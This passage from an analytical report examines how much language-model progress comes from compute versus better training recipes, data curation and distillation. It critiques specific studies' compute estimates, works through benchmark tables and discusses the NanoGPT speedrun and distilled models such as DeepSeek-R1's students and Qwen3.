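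Efficiency also varies a great deal within companies. After removing the period and developer effects, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of that spread must be error in the compute figures, and some reflects fine-tuning. With a spread this wide, the model that reaches a threshold with the least compute could easily be unusual. Flan-UL2 and Minitron 4B both look about six times as efficient as their developers' typical models of the time, which is why the individual-model row shows almost no change.

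If small developers are included and Flan-UL2 is still the starting point, the fall in compute is close to 8,000-fold, but this number is much less reliable. The model that passed 15% with the least compute used about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For a small developer's model trained with that much compute, the regression predicts a score of about 0.5%, even in the last period. Reaching 15% would normally take some 30,000 times as much compute. A wrong token count, or a small model that learned from a large one, seems a likelier explanation than a training recipe that good. The 15% threshold is also low, since a normalized 15% means answering 23.5% of the questions correctly when guessing gets 10%.

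### Compute's share and the efficiency factor

The main regression has one period term for models of every size, so it assumes that the field's shared progress multiplies effective compute by the same factor, 7.5, at the frontier and below it. This is why the table has the same +0.7 for shared progress in both columns. The frontier result therefore does not show that better recipes add little to the best models.

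The share of progress credited to recipes depends on how much compute grew alongside them. If compute grows 5,000-fold and recipes improve 7.5-fold, recipes account for 19% of the growth in effective compute, counted in orders of magnitude. If compute had grown only tenfold, the same recipes would account for 47%. With 5,000-fold growth in compute, even a 50-fold improvement in recipes would leave compute with more than two-thirds of the total. A large share for compute therefore shows that compute grew quickly, but it puts no useful limit on how much recipes improved.

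### Large models and small ones

Mertens and colleagues also ran the regression on the 122 models from major developers, and then separately on the models below and above that group's median training compute. They published the coefficients for each half without converting them. The last column applies their formula to the coefficients.

| Sample | Compute coefficient (standard error) | Shared progress by the last period (standard error) | Compute factor |
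|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 0.789 (0.192) | 0.692 (0.128) | 7.5× |
| Major developers, 122 models | 0.885 (0.142) | 0.307 (0.230) | 2.2× |
| Smaller half, 61 models | 1.096 (0.240) | 0.257 (0.468) | 1.7× |
| Larger half, 61 models | 0.467 (0.116) | 0.799 (0.271) | 51× |

For the larger models, 0.799 / 0.467 is 1.71, and 10^1.71 is about 51. For the smaller models, 0.257 / 1.096 is 0.23, and 10^0.23 is about 1.7. Taken at face value, these figures mean that shared progress helped large models about thirty times as much as small ones, the opposite of what the headline result suggests.

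The standard errors are too large to support that conclusion. Even if the compute coefficients were exactly right, the 95% intervals would overlap, running from about 4× to 700× for the larger models and from 0.25× to 12× for the smaller ones. The true uncertainty is greater, because the compute coefficients are uncertain too and because standard errors that group models by developer tend to be too small with only ten developers.

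Much of the 51× also comes from the flat slope among large models. With the slope from the full sample, the same period term would give only 10×. The flat slope could mean that extra compute adds less at that scale, but random errors in the compute figures would also flatten it, and those figures are least accurate for the largest proprietary models.

A separate test in the paper let the compute coefficient change over time. It rose from 0.642 in the first period to 0.802 in the last, an increase of 0.160 with a standard error of 0.193, so Mertens and colleagues report no significant change. Over the four orders of magnitude from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, an increase of 0.160 would add 0.64 to the log-odds, nearly as much as all the shared progress in the main regression. The test therefore doesn't show that the slope stayed the same, because the data are consistent with both parallel lines and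 gains that grow substantially with scale.

### How much compute went into GPT-4.5?

The 5,000-fold growth in compute depends on one figure, GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has never published. Mertens and colleagues put it at 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10²⁷, using estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. They acknowledge that the site's estimates are very uncertain.

The site's owner, Alan D. Thompson (2026), who is not the Thompson on the study, says he estimates a model's size from prices, hardware supply, rumours and benchmark scores, including MMLU-Pro. This makes the regression partly circular, because a high score can raise the compute estimate that is then used to explain the score.

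Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 60 times lower. That estimate is also rough and has the same weakness of relying on benchmark scores. Hardware gives a more independent check. Epoch AI estimates in its analysis of OpenAI's spending that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of peak speed, this comes to between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* cites estimates of about ten times GPT-4's compute, which would be 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.

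The next table shows the frontier comparison recalculated for each estimate, with the coefficient kept at 0.789. The last column combines shared progress, the developer's methods and the individual model into one efficiency factor.

| Estimate for GPT-4.5 | FLOP | Growth from Llama 2 70B | Compute's part of the gain | Efficiency factor for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | 4 × 10²⁷ | 5,000× | 115% | 0.33× |
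| Hardware, high end | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 700× | 88% | 2.4× |
| Hardware, low end | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 150× | 68% | 11× |
| Epoch AI, from benchmarks | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 80× | 59% | 21× |

The top row implies that GPT-4.5 used its compute only a third as efficiently as Llama 2 70B, despite 19 months of progress. That is hard to believe, even though GPT-4.5 disappointed many people. OpenAI attributed the model to more compute and data "along with architecture and optimization innovations." Compute still accounts for most of the gain in every row, so the study's ranking holds. But the efficiency factor ranges from a loss to a 21-fold gain, depending on the estimate.

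The high figure probably comes partly from how the study counts parameters in mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training compute calculated from the active parameters is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Mertens and colleagues list 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches a calculation from the total parameters and is 18 times too high.

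This affects the study's main robustness check, which repeats the analysis without the LifeArchitect estimates. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the top model of the last period, and compute remains the largest factor. From Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3, the score rose from 30.2% to 73.2%, a gain of 1.84 in log-odds (the paper prints 2.5, apparently carried over from GPT-4.5). With the study's compute figure and main coefficient, compute grew about 80-fold and accounts for 81% of the gain. With compute based on active parameters, it grew only about fourfold and accounts for 26%. All other factors combined would then be equivalent to about a 50-fold increase in compute. The correction would also raise DeepSeek's estimated efficiency far above the study's 2.3×.

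Correcting one model without changing the coefficient is only approximate, because other mixture-of-experts models in the data may need the same correction. But the version of the frontier result that doesn't rely on guesses about proprietary models depends on a counting error.

Starting from Llama 2 70B also exaggerates the growth in compute. GPT-4, a better model, came out four months earlier, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about 26 times as much. Part of the 5,000-fold growth is therefore the gap that already existed between Meta's open model and OpenAI's closed one. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the hardware estimates imply growth of only 6× to 27×.

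### Reasoning models

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. This is sensible for a regression on training compute, but it excludes one of the period's largest changes in method. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning techniques let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. When Mertens and colleagues included the ten models, they attributed less of frontier progress to scale, though compute was still the largest factor.

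The estimates also depend on the test. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, shared progress was 11× instead of 7.5×, and the spread between efficient and inefficient models from the same developer was 186× instead of 41×. Compute's share at the frontier was about three-quarters.

### Yearly rates

The study reports total factors, so comparing them with other estimates requires dates. The table below uses the midpoints of the first and last periods for shared progress, which are about 19.5 months apart, and the release dates of Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 for the frontier. The 15% series starts in January 2023, as in the paper, and the calculation assumes Minitron 4B came out in July 2024.

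| Measure | Total factor | Dates assumed | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared progress, all models | 7.5× | Apr 2023 – Nov 2024 | 3.5× |
| Shared progress, larger half of major developers' models | 51× | Apr 2023 – Nov 2024 | 11× |
| Shared progress, smaller half | 1.7× | Apr 2023 – Nov 2024 | 1.4× |
| Frontier efficiency, hardware estimates for GPT-4.5 | 2.4× – 11× | Jul 2023 – Feb 2025 | 1.7× – 4.4× |
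| Frontier efficiency, Epoch AI's estimate from benchmarks | 21× | Jul 2023 – Feb 2025 | 6.5× |
| Compute for a 15% score, major developers | 50× | Jan 2023 – Jul 2024 | 14× |
| Compute for a 15% score, all developers | 8,000× | Jan 2023 – Mar 2025 | 63× |

The paper does not date the final model, so the last row uses the end of the dataset as its release date. An earlier release would make the rate even higher. Spreading Minitron 4B's record over the same 26 months instead would lower the major developers' rate from 14× to about 6× a year.

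The catch-up rate of 14× is close to the median of 16× on the Artificial Analysis index, and the shared rate of 3.5× is close to the older 3× for pre-training. On the central figures, catch-up is several times faster than frontier progress even within one dataset and on one test. Most of that difference comes from comparing Nvidia with Google. Without the change of company, compute at 15% would have fallen about fivefold, or 3× a year.

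## Pre-training and data curation in the measure

The 7.5× of shared progress that Mertens and colleagues estimated covers everything the field learned in that period, from better network designs to cleaner training text. Algorithmic progress as defined here includes changes to both the model and its training data. Developers can change the model's architecture (the network's design), the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training) and hyperparameters such as the learning rate. They can also change the training data. How much of the progress comes from each source affects who can use it and how long it can continue.

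### Filtering, mixing and rewriting

Developers curate data by extracting the text from raw web pages, removing duplicates and filtering out pages that look useless. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI left most of the filtering to Reddit users by collecting pages they had linked to and upvoted. OpenWebText, a public imitation of that dataset, has about 9 billion tokens. Newer datasets start from scrapes of the whole web and rely on a classifier, a small model that scores each page. FineWeb-Edu keeps the pages its classifier rates as educational. For UltraFineWeb, researchers trained the classifier to predict which pages would make a model perform better.

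Mixing means choosing how much of each kind of text to train the model on. For example, when DeepMind trained Gopher in 2021, 27% of the text came from books and 10% from news.

Rewriting uses a language model to rephrase good text. A model learns less each time it is trained on the same text, so a developer who is short of good mathematics text can get more out of several rewritten versions than out of repeating the original. The developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese open model, found that rewriting worked better than repetition. If the rewriting model is stronger than the one being trained, rewriting becomes a form of distillation.

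The usual formula for training compute leaves out the compute used to curate data. The omission hardly matters for filtering. Scoring a token takes about two operations per parameter, so running a 100-million-parameter classifier over 15 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.03% of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. Rewriting data can take far more compute. Generating a trillion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model takes at least 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about eight times what it takes to train a 3-billion-parameter model on the result.

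### Why loss cannot compare datasets

Pretraining loss works well for comparing models that learned from the same text. It can mislead when the training data differ, because the loss on any test text has two parts:

loss = unpredictability of the test text + mismatch between the model's predictions and that text

A model learns the patterns of its training data. More training reduces the mismatch between the model's predictions and the test text, but if the training data differ from that text, some mismatch remains however long training continues. A developer can therefore lower the test loss by choosing training data that resemble the test text.

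Suppose one model trains on ordinary web text and has a loss of 3.0 on forum posts and 2.6 on textbooks. Another uses the same compute on text filtered for educational value, and its losses are 3.6 and 2.3. The first model has the lower average loss on a test split evenly between forum posts and textbooks, 2.80 against 2.95, but the second does better on textbooks alone. No test text is neutral between them, so the same filter can appear to save compute or waste it, depending on the test.

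This affects several of the rates above. The older estimate of about 3× a year uses loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text, so it counts better data only to the extent that they lower loss on similar text. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs and Transformers on the same web text, so their comparison excludes any gain from better data. The problem is smaller when developers use similar mixtures of training data, which may be why the open models in Ivanov's study ranked much the same on web text and code.

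Benchmarks avoid the need for a neutral text, since people can agree that a model should answer science questions correctly even if they don't care how well it predicts spam. Gains from data curation therefore appear mainly in benchmark scores. But a benchmark also favours some training data, and a developer can choose text that suits it.

### Millidge's case for data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that forecasters should divide AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, instead of calling everything except compute "algorithmic". He pointed out that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's much older Llama 2, despite having almost the same architecture and training setup. He attributed nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which are more plentiful and much closer to the skills that people test. He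 suggested that Llama 2 is probably better at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, a skill that nobody measures.

He could think of few algorithmic changes with a comparable effect. The main ones were reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and an extra training stage between pre-training and post-training, and both depend heavily on data. He also cited the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data. Each took in around $1 billion a year, mostly from the big AI developers, as far as he could tell.

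Epoch AI makes a similar point with GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's recipe would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, which is hard to believe because the two networks have fairly similar designs.

Millidge said he based his case on experience, without detailed evidence. The Qwen3 comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of better text, because training on more text takes more compute, and only the gain from better text counts as a better recipe. He proposed testing this directly by training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on both 2022 data and 2025 data, with the same compute each time. He said he would bet heavily that the data matters more.

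Even if he is right, there is a good reason to keep data in the count. Filtering that halves the compute needed for some capability saves as much as a new optimizer that does the same. The two are also hard to separate, because the classifier that filters the data is itself an algorithm. But developers can reuse a better optimizer on any task, whereas they have to pay experts again for each new subject, and there is only so much web text to filter. A single rate is fine for describing past progress, but a forecast has to treat data and algorithms separately because their limits differ.

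### Patel and Han's grid

In September 2026, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published experiments that were a larger version of the test Millidge had proposed. They used seven yearly model recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and seven datasets, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb.

Patel and Han trained combinations of the two at five levels of compute, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each level they tried several network sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on unseen text. Loss is a fair measure for this choice because the training and test text come from the same dataset. They then compared the combinations by average score on ten benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. The gains below are reductions in the compute needed to match the 2019 version's score.

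| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| New data, old model recipe | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| New model recipe, old data | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× |

Patel and Han summarized this as 3.24 times as much gain from data as from models, the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7. In orders of magnitude, data account for about two-thirds of the sum of the two separate gains.

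However, changing the data and the model recipe together saved only about 15×, less than the 44× that multiplying their separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× would give. A developer who switched to the new data first would have gained 12× from it and then only about 1.25× from the new model recipe. Switching the model recipe first would have gained 3.7×, followed by about 4× from the data. Data's share of the combined gain, measured in orders of magnitude, is therefore about 90% in the first case and just over half in the second.

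Patel and Han call the two kinds of improvement mostly independent because the sum of a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. That result is for a single compute level, about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. With both improvements, a model needs less than 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach the target score, and the newer model recipes may help less in such small runs. Noise in the scores could also explain part of the shortfall.

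### How far the grid's result extends

The grid's small scale may give data a larger share, relative to models, than it has at the frontier. Patel and Han think that much research on model design matters mainly because it makes large training runs possible. A change that keeps a large network from becoming unstable or running out of memory may save no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP. They also suspect that clean data matters most to small networks, which have little capacity to waste.

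The choice of datasets could bias the result the other way. Most of them are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Patel and Han did not test private collections, text written by paid experts, or text generated by models, which are the kinds of data Millidge had most in mind.

The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, which combines 22 sources, including scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, but the ranking might well have been different on a coding test. Part of the 12× may therefore reflect how closely later datasets match this kind of test.

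Patel and Han also gave every combination a good balance between network size and amount of text. The grid's data and model gains therefore both exclude the 2022 correction to that balance, which is one of the two large gains Gundlach and colleagues found. This is one reason the grid's combined rate of 1.57× a year is well below the older 3×.

### A contest with fixed data

The NanoGPT speedrun measures catch-up progress from changes to the model and the software alone, because the dataset is fixed and there is no stronger model to learn from. Contestants try to reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public dataset of web text, in as little time as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The contest began with code that Andrej Karpathy published in 2024 for training the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. That code took the equivalent of 45 minutes on the same hardware to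 reach the target loss. It processed 10 billion tokens and used about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is within the range of the grid.

| Date | Record time | Speedup over the original code |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1× |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes | 15× |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19× |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 31× |
| October 2026, before the 28th | 39.9 seconds | 68× |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 400× |

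METR (2026) classified the 77 records set up to March 2026. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries accounted for a 6.7× speedup, adaptations of existing ideas for 3.0×, and ideas invented in the contest for 1.6×, which together make up the 31×. Most of the speedup came from relatively simple changes. In one record, switching to a newly released software tool for attention, the part of a Transformer that relates tokens to one another, cut the time substantially.

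The first 20 records cut the training time 15-fold in eight months. They mostly caught up with published research, and only one introduced a new idea, an optimizer called Muon. Over the next 14 months, when a third of the records contained new ideas, the time fell by a factor of 2.1, or about 1.9× a year. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025. A contestant starting from an outdated recipe can make very fast catch-up progress for a while without any new discovery.

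Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, spread the gain over the period since GPT-2's release in 2019 and got 1.6× a year in FLOP. Gundlach also estimated that almost all of the speedup within the contest came from using fewer operations, and that running them faster contributed only about 1.1×. Much of this saving came from needing less text. By the time contestants had made the code about 14 times faster, it needed 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion.

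Epoch AI notes that *Algorithmic progress in language models* found larger gains in data efficiency than in parameter efficiency, though with wide uncertainty. Better data could explain this, but so could improvements on the model side, since the speedrun contestants needed far fewer tokens with the dataset unchanged.

The contest also casts doubt on the grid's 3.7× as a measure of what better models can do. Contestants had saved about 31× by March 2026 at a similar scale. With that figure in place of 3.7×, models would have contributed more than data. The comparison somewhat favors models, since contestants tuned their code for one small network and one target loss, whereas Patel and Han used general recipes and measured benchmark scores. Still, it suggests that the yearly public recipes fell well short of the best possible ones for small runs.

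Some of the contest's gains carry over to larger models. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large open models, adopted Muon. Gundlach found similar but slightly smaller savings when contestants' methods were tried on a 1.5-billion-parameter network. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has warned that some of the methods probably won't scale.

### Six seconds and a lookup table

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) estimated that GPT-2's training time on fixed hardware had fallen about 700-fold since 2019, and found no clear sign that progress in the contest had sped up. Ten weeks later, the record training time fell by 83% in one step.

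*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes a method in which ordinary processors that had been mostly idle built a table from 37 billion tokens of training text while the main chips trained the network. The table lists the tokens that most often follow a given sequence. The network receives the most common ones as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

The loss was between 0.03 and 0.19 on some passages that appear in the table only a few times, including lines from *Moby-Dick*, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints. Brunborg says that most of the improvement comes from more ordinary phrases.

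This record holds the data fixed only loosely. The text comes from the same source, but the system uses far more of it than the network trains on. The usual formula for training compute also leaves out the lookup work. A system that can look up the next word may match GPT-2's loss without matching its other abilities. The drop from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds is valid under the contest's rules, but it doesn't mean that training recipes in general improved sixfold.

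### Byrnes's breakdown

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026), an AI safety researcher who says he has no experience training language models, tried to account for training-efficiency gains by category. He estimated that better learning algorithms, excluding the Transformer itself and well-chosen hyperparameters, had improved efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or around 30% a year. He allowed 2× to 3× for mixture-of-experts networks, less than 1.5× for five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues had examined, and another 2× for everything they had left out.

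He put data in a category of its own, along with methods for handling longer texts and software that makes better use of chips. He expects the gains from such software to run out, since no chip can run faster than its peak speed.

This is why Byrnes doubts a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which compounds to about 16,000× over seven years. Byrnes suspects that some of it counts the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and they run at 40% of peak speed instead of 60% because they spend more time waiting for one another. Engineers then restore the speed to 60%. The company might call this a 1.5× algorithmic gain, but any estimate that counted the new chips at 60% already includes it. A measure based on FLOP avoids this double counting, because idle chips perform no operations.

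Byrnes checked his breakdown against nanochat, Karpathy's newer project, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold reduction. He suggested 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from software that uses the chips better, and 8× from data. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so his account is possible, but other combinations would fit just as well.

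Gundlach examined the contribution of data more closely, using Karpathy's earlier reproductions of GPT-2, trained on FineWeb-Edu. The large version matched the original's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a short passage, with less than a third of the tokens, and the small version did so with about a tenth. But OpenAI had probably gone over its small dataset many times, and it had not known the best balance between text and network size. Gundlach thinks better text alone, with the amount held fixed, accounted for a gain of 2× to 4×. The rest came from how developers used the data, which a new training recipe could have improved without a better filter.

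### Gopher's lead on HellaSwag

One reader replied to Byrnes that public evidence contradicts his low figure for algorithms. The reader argued that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only a handful of innovations, while recent open models contain dozens, and put the gain from Muon alone at about 2×. The reader also compared the HellaSwag scores of three model families. Gopher, from 2021, matched Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, with roughly a tenth of the compute. None of the three used distillation or data aimed at the test. The reader saw this as a large gain from algorithms, although Gopher's paper described no method that would obviously explain it.

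Byrnes answered that the training data could explain it. The other two families were trained on a dataset called the Pile, while DeepMind's data had about 20 times as much text from books and far more news. He granted that better-kept secrets or better tuning at DeepMind could also be responsible.

The comparison somewhat favours his reading, because Cerebras-GPT and Pythia came from different developers but shared a dataset, and both trailed Gopher by a similar margin. It is weak evidence about progress over time, since Gopher was the oldest of the three and the most efficient. It does show that two developers' recipes can differ in efficiency by 10× at about the same date, for reasons outsiders can't identify.

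The reader's point about chip use was better supported. Published figures for large training runs between 2019 and 2025 range from 30% to 55% of peak speed, with no strong trend. Byrnes revised his essay to reflect this.

### Leaders, followers and curated data

General filtering can help both frontier and catch-up companies waste less compute on useless pages. But the frontier company may run out of good text first. Suppose a filter keeps 5 trillion of 100 trillion tokens. A catch-up company whose small model needs 5 trillion can train on each page once. A frontier company that needs 50 trillion has to train on everything ten times, loosen the filter or find other text. Rewriting text could ease the shortage, but Patel and Han did not test how well it works and list this among the main open questions.

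The GPT-2 reproductions fit this pattern, with a saving of about 10× for the small network and 3× to 4× for the large one, but they are poor evidence for it because OpenAI's original choices of network size and amount of text were further from ideal for the small version. Gundlach also points to experiments with FineWeb in which the advantage of better data was large early in training, then levelled off, and later grew again. A saving measured at one scale may therefore be weak evidence of the saving at another.

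Private data can favour the leader. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. Byrnes reasons that companies would be unlikely to spend that much unless the data improved their best models. A follower can download FineWeb for free, but not these private collections. Until the follower finds a substitute, the gain from private data counts towards frontier progress but not catch-up.

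Training data chosen to suit known tests favours followers. The first company to reach a certain score may have trained its model before the test existed, but later companies know the test's format and subject matter and can collect suitable examples. Ho and colleagues found an advantage of 0.12 capability units on advertised benchmarks, though this could be due to chance. If a follower had an advantage of that size and the first company did not, it would look like a 2× saving in compute by their formula. Over one year, a true rate of 5× would then be measured as 10×.

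Leading developers also choose training data to suit benchmarks, which can inflate frontier scores. This advantage disappears on a new benchmark that nobody has prepared for. Comparing old and new training datasets on such a benchmark, at several levels of compute well above 10¹⁹ FLOP, would help separate the explanations. If the new data saved less compute on this benchmark than on older ones, some of the original saving came from preparing for the older ones. If the saving shrank as compute grew, better data would be helping followers more than leaders.

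## Distillation in the measure

Rewriting training text with a stronger model is one form of distillation. More direct forms train a student model to reproduce what a teacher model predicts or writes. The usual compute figure covers only the student's training, so a follower that learned from a good teacher can appear to have a much better training recipe than it does.

### What the student learns from

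In ordinary pre-training, a model sees which token came next but learns nothing about the alternatives. The original form of distillation replaces that one token with the teacher's full set of probabilities. If p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's, the loss at each position is

ordinary text: −ln q(actual next token)

distillation: the sum over every token v of p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

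Suppose a sentence begins "She poured herself a cup of" and continues with "tea". Ordinary training uses only "tea" as the target. A teacher model might give tea a probability of 45%, coffee 40% and everything else 15%, and the student model gets all of these probabilities from one passage. Estimating the 45% to within roughly five percentage points from ordinary text would take about a hundred similar passages.

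Developers who cannot see the teacher's probabilities can train on its written answers instead. Each position again supplies only one token, so the advantage comes from what the text contains. Web pages often give a result without the working, whereas a teacher can write out a full solution to any problem, and the developer can discard solutions that end in a wrong answer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek passed on much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models with only about 4 billion tokens.

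Training a student model only on good solutions does not show it what to do after making a mistake. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write its own attempt and comparing its probabilities with the teacher's at every token. Reinforcement learning also uses the student's own attempts, but often gives only one score for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the information per attempt at O(1) bits for reinforcement learning and O(T) for on-policy distillation, where T is the number of tokens. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit, however long the solution is. On a 5,000-token solution, the teacher provides 5,000 comparisons, though many add little because the two models already agree on most tokens.

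### DistilBERT and the missing teacher

Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration of distillation in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*. Their student model was 40% smaller than BERT, a language model from Google, and ran 60% faster. It kept 97% of BERT's measured language ability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* puts the student's training compute at 3% of BERT's.

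Training the student with 3% of BERT's compute would count as a 33-fold gain in compute efficiency. That somewhat overstates the gain, because an ordinary model with 97% of BERT's score would also have taken less compute than BERT. The 3% also excludes the compute used to train BERT. Someone starting from nothing would have to train both models, which takes 103% of BERT's compute, and also run BERT over the student's training text.

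### A tenth of the GPU-hours

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares distillation with reinforcement learning. Both methods started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from larger models' written answers, and both used mathematics and coding problems. The tests used to compare them include AIME, a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

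| Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU-hours. Alibaba's researchers also argue that it widened the range of problems the model could solve. With 64 tries per problem, the distilled model solved 93.3% of AIME 2024 at least once, up from 90.0%, while reinforcement learning did not change that figure. But each year's competition has only 30 problems, so the gains on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 are one problem each.

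The 1,800 hours do not include training the teacher. Alibaba had already trained its large models with reinforcement learning, and distillation passed the results to the small models without repeating that training. The comparison shows that a company with a strong large model should distill its small ones from it, but not that anyone could have reached the same ability from scratch with a tenth of the compute.

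Alibaba made Qwen3-30B-A3B, the newer model in Scher's Qwen comparison, in the same way. After pre-training it on about 36 trillion tokens, Alibaba trained it on teacher models' answers, with and without reasoning. The model then generated its own answers, and training moved its probabilities closer to those of Qwen3-32B or the flagship, Qwen3-235B-A22B. The flagship uses 22 billion parameters per token, so its pre-training took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding that to the student's compute would shrink the reduction from elevenfold to about 1.6-fold.

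Alibaba also used its older Qwen2.5 models to prepare pre-training text. The models wrote trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, and code, and cleaned up trillions more extracted from PDF files. Even the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B therefore learned partly from the model family that Scher compared it with.

### The ceiling

The distillation loss falls to zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, including where the teacher is wrong, so imitation cannot improve the student beyond that point. Distillation can therefore help a student reach a given level of performance with less compute, but it does not ordinarily make the student better than the teacher.

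By Ho and colleagues' formula, a recipe that made all training five times as efficient would improve a model trained with the teacher's full compute by 0.27 capability units, about half a year of frontier progress. Distillation that cut to a fifth the compute needed to match the teacher would not improve a model trained with that much compute.

Four of the student models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers illustrate the limit. All four started as Qwen2.5 models. MATH contains competition math problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

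| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

None of the four distilled models matched R1, and the smaller ones fell further behind. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 4.5 points below R1 on MATH but 22.4 points below it on GPQA. Accordingly, Epoch AI finds that distillation cut pre-training compute several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. A catch-up rate based on mathematics tests alone would greatly overstate how fast followers were catching up overall.

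### Students that pass their teachers

A student model can outperform its teacher if it also learns from another source. Before reinforcement learning, Alibaba fine-tuned its Qwen3 flagship on solutions from QwQ-32B, an older and smaller reasoning model that scores 79.5% on AIME 2024. The flagship scored 70.1% when reinforcement learning began and 85.1% after 170 steps. Reinforcement learning therefore took the flagship past QwQ-32B, although fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions could have achieved more than 70.1% if Alibaba had not deliberately kept that stage short.

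A distilled model can beat its teacher on a few tests more easily than it can overall. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia compressed a 15-billion-parameter model to 8 billion parameters. The smaller model, Minitron 8B, beat its teacher on two of nine tests, including grade-school mathematics, and trailed it on the other seven.

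Newer methods aim to make the student better than its teacher. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) compares the teacher with a reference model, such as the teacher before its reinforcement learning, and pushes the student past the teacher in the direction in which the teacher differs from the reference. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the changes that reinforcement learning made to a 4-billion-parameter model to guide an 8-billion-parameter student. Each training step takes 20% longer than in ordinary on-policy distillation. If this works for much larger models, developers could do the expensive trial and error on a small model and transfer the gains to a frontier model, in which case distillation would directly raise the capability frontier.

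Leading companies already train on their own models' outputs. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that these companies keep some models for internal use only, to generate training data. He infers that a mid-sized Claude Sonnet once overtook the larger Claude Opus because it had learned from versions of Opus. A compute figure for such a model leaves out the unreleased teacher's compute, which makes the frontier recipe look more efficient than it is.

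### Three ways to count Minitron 4B

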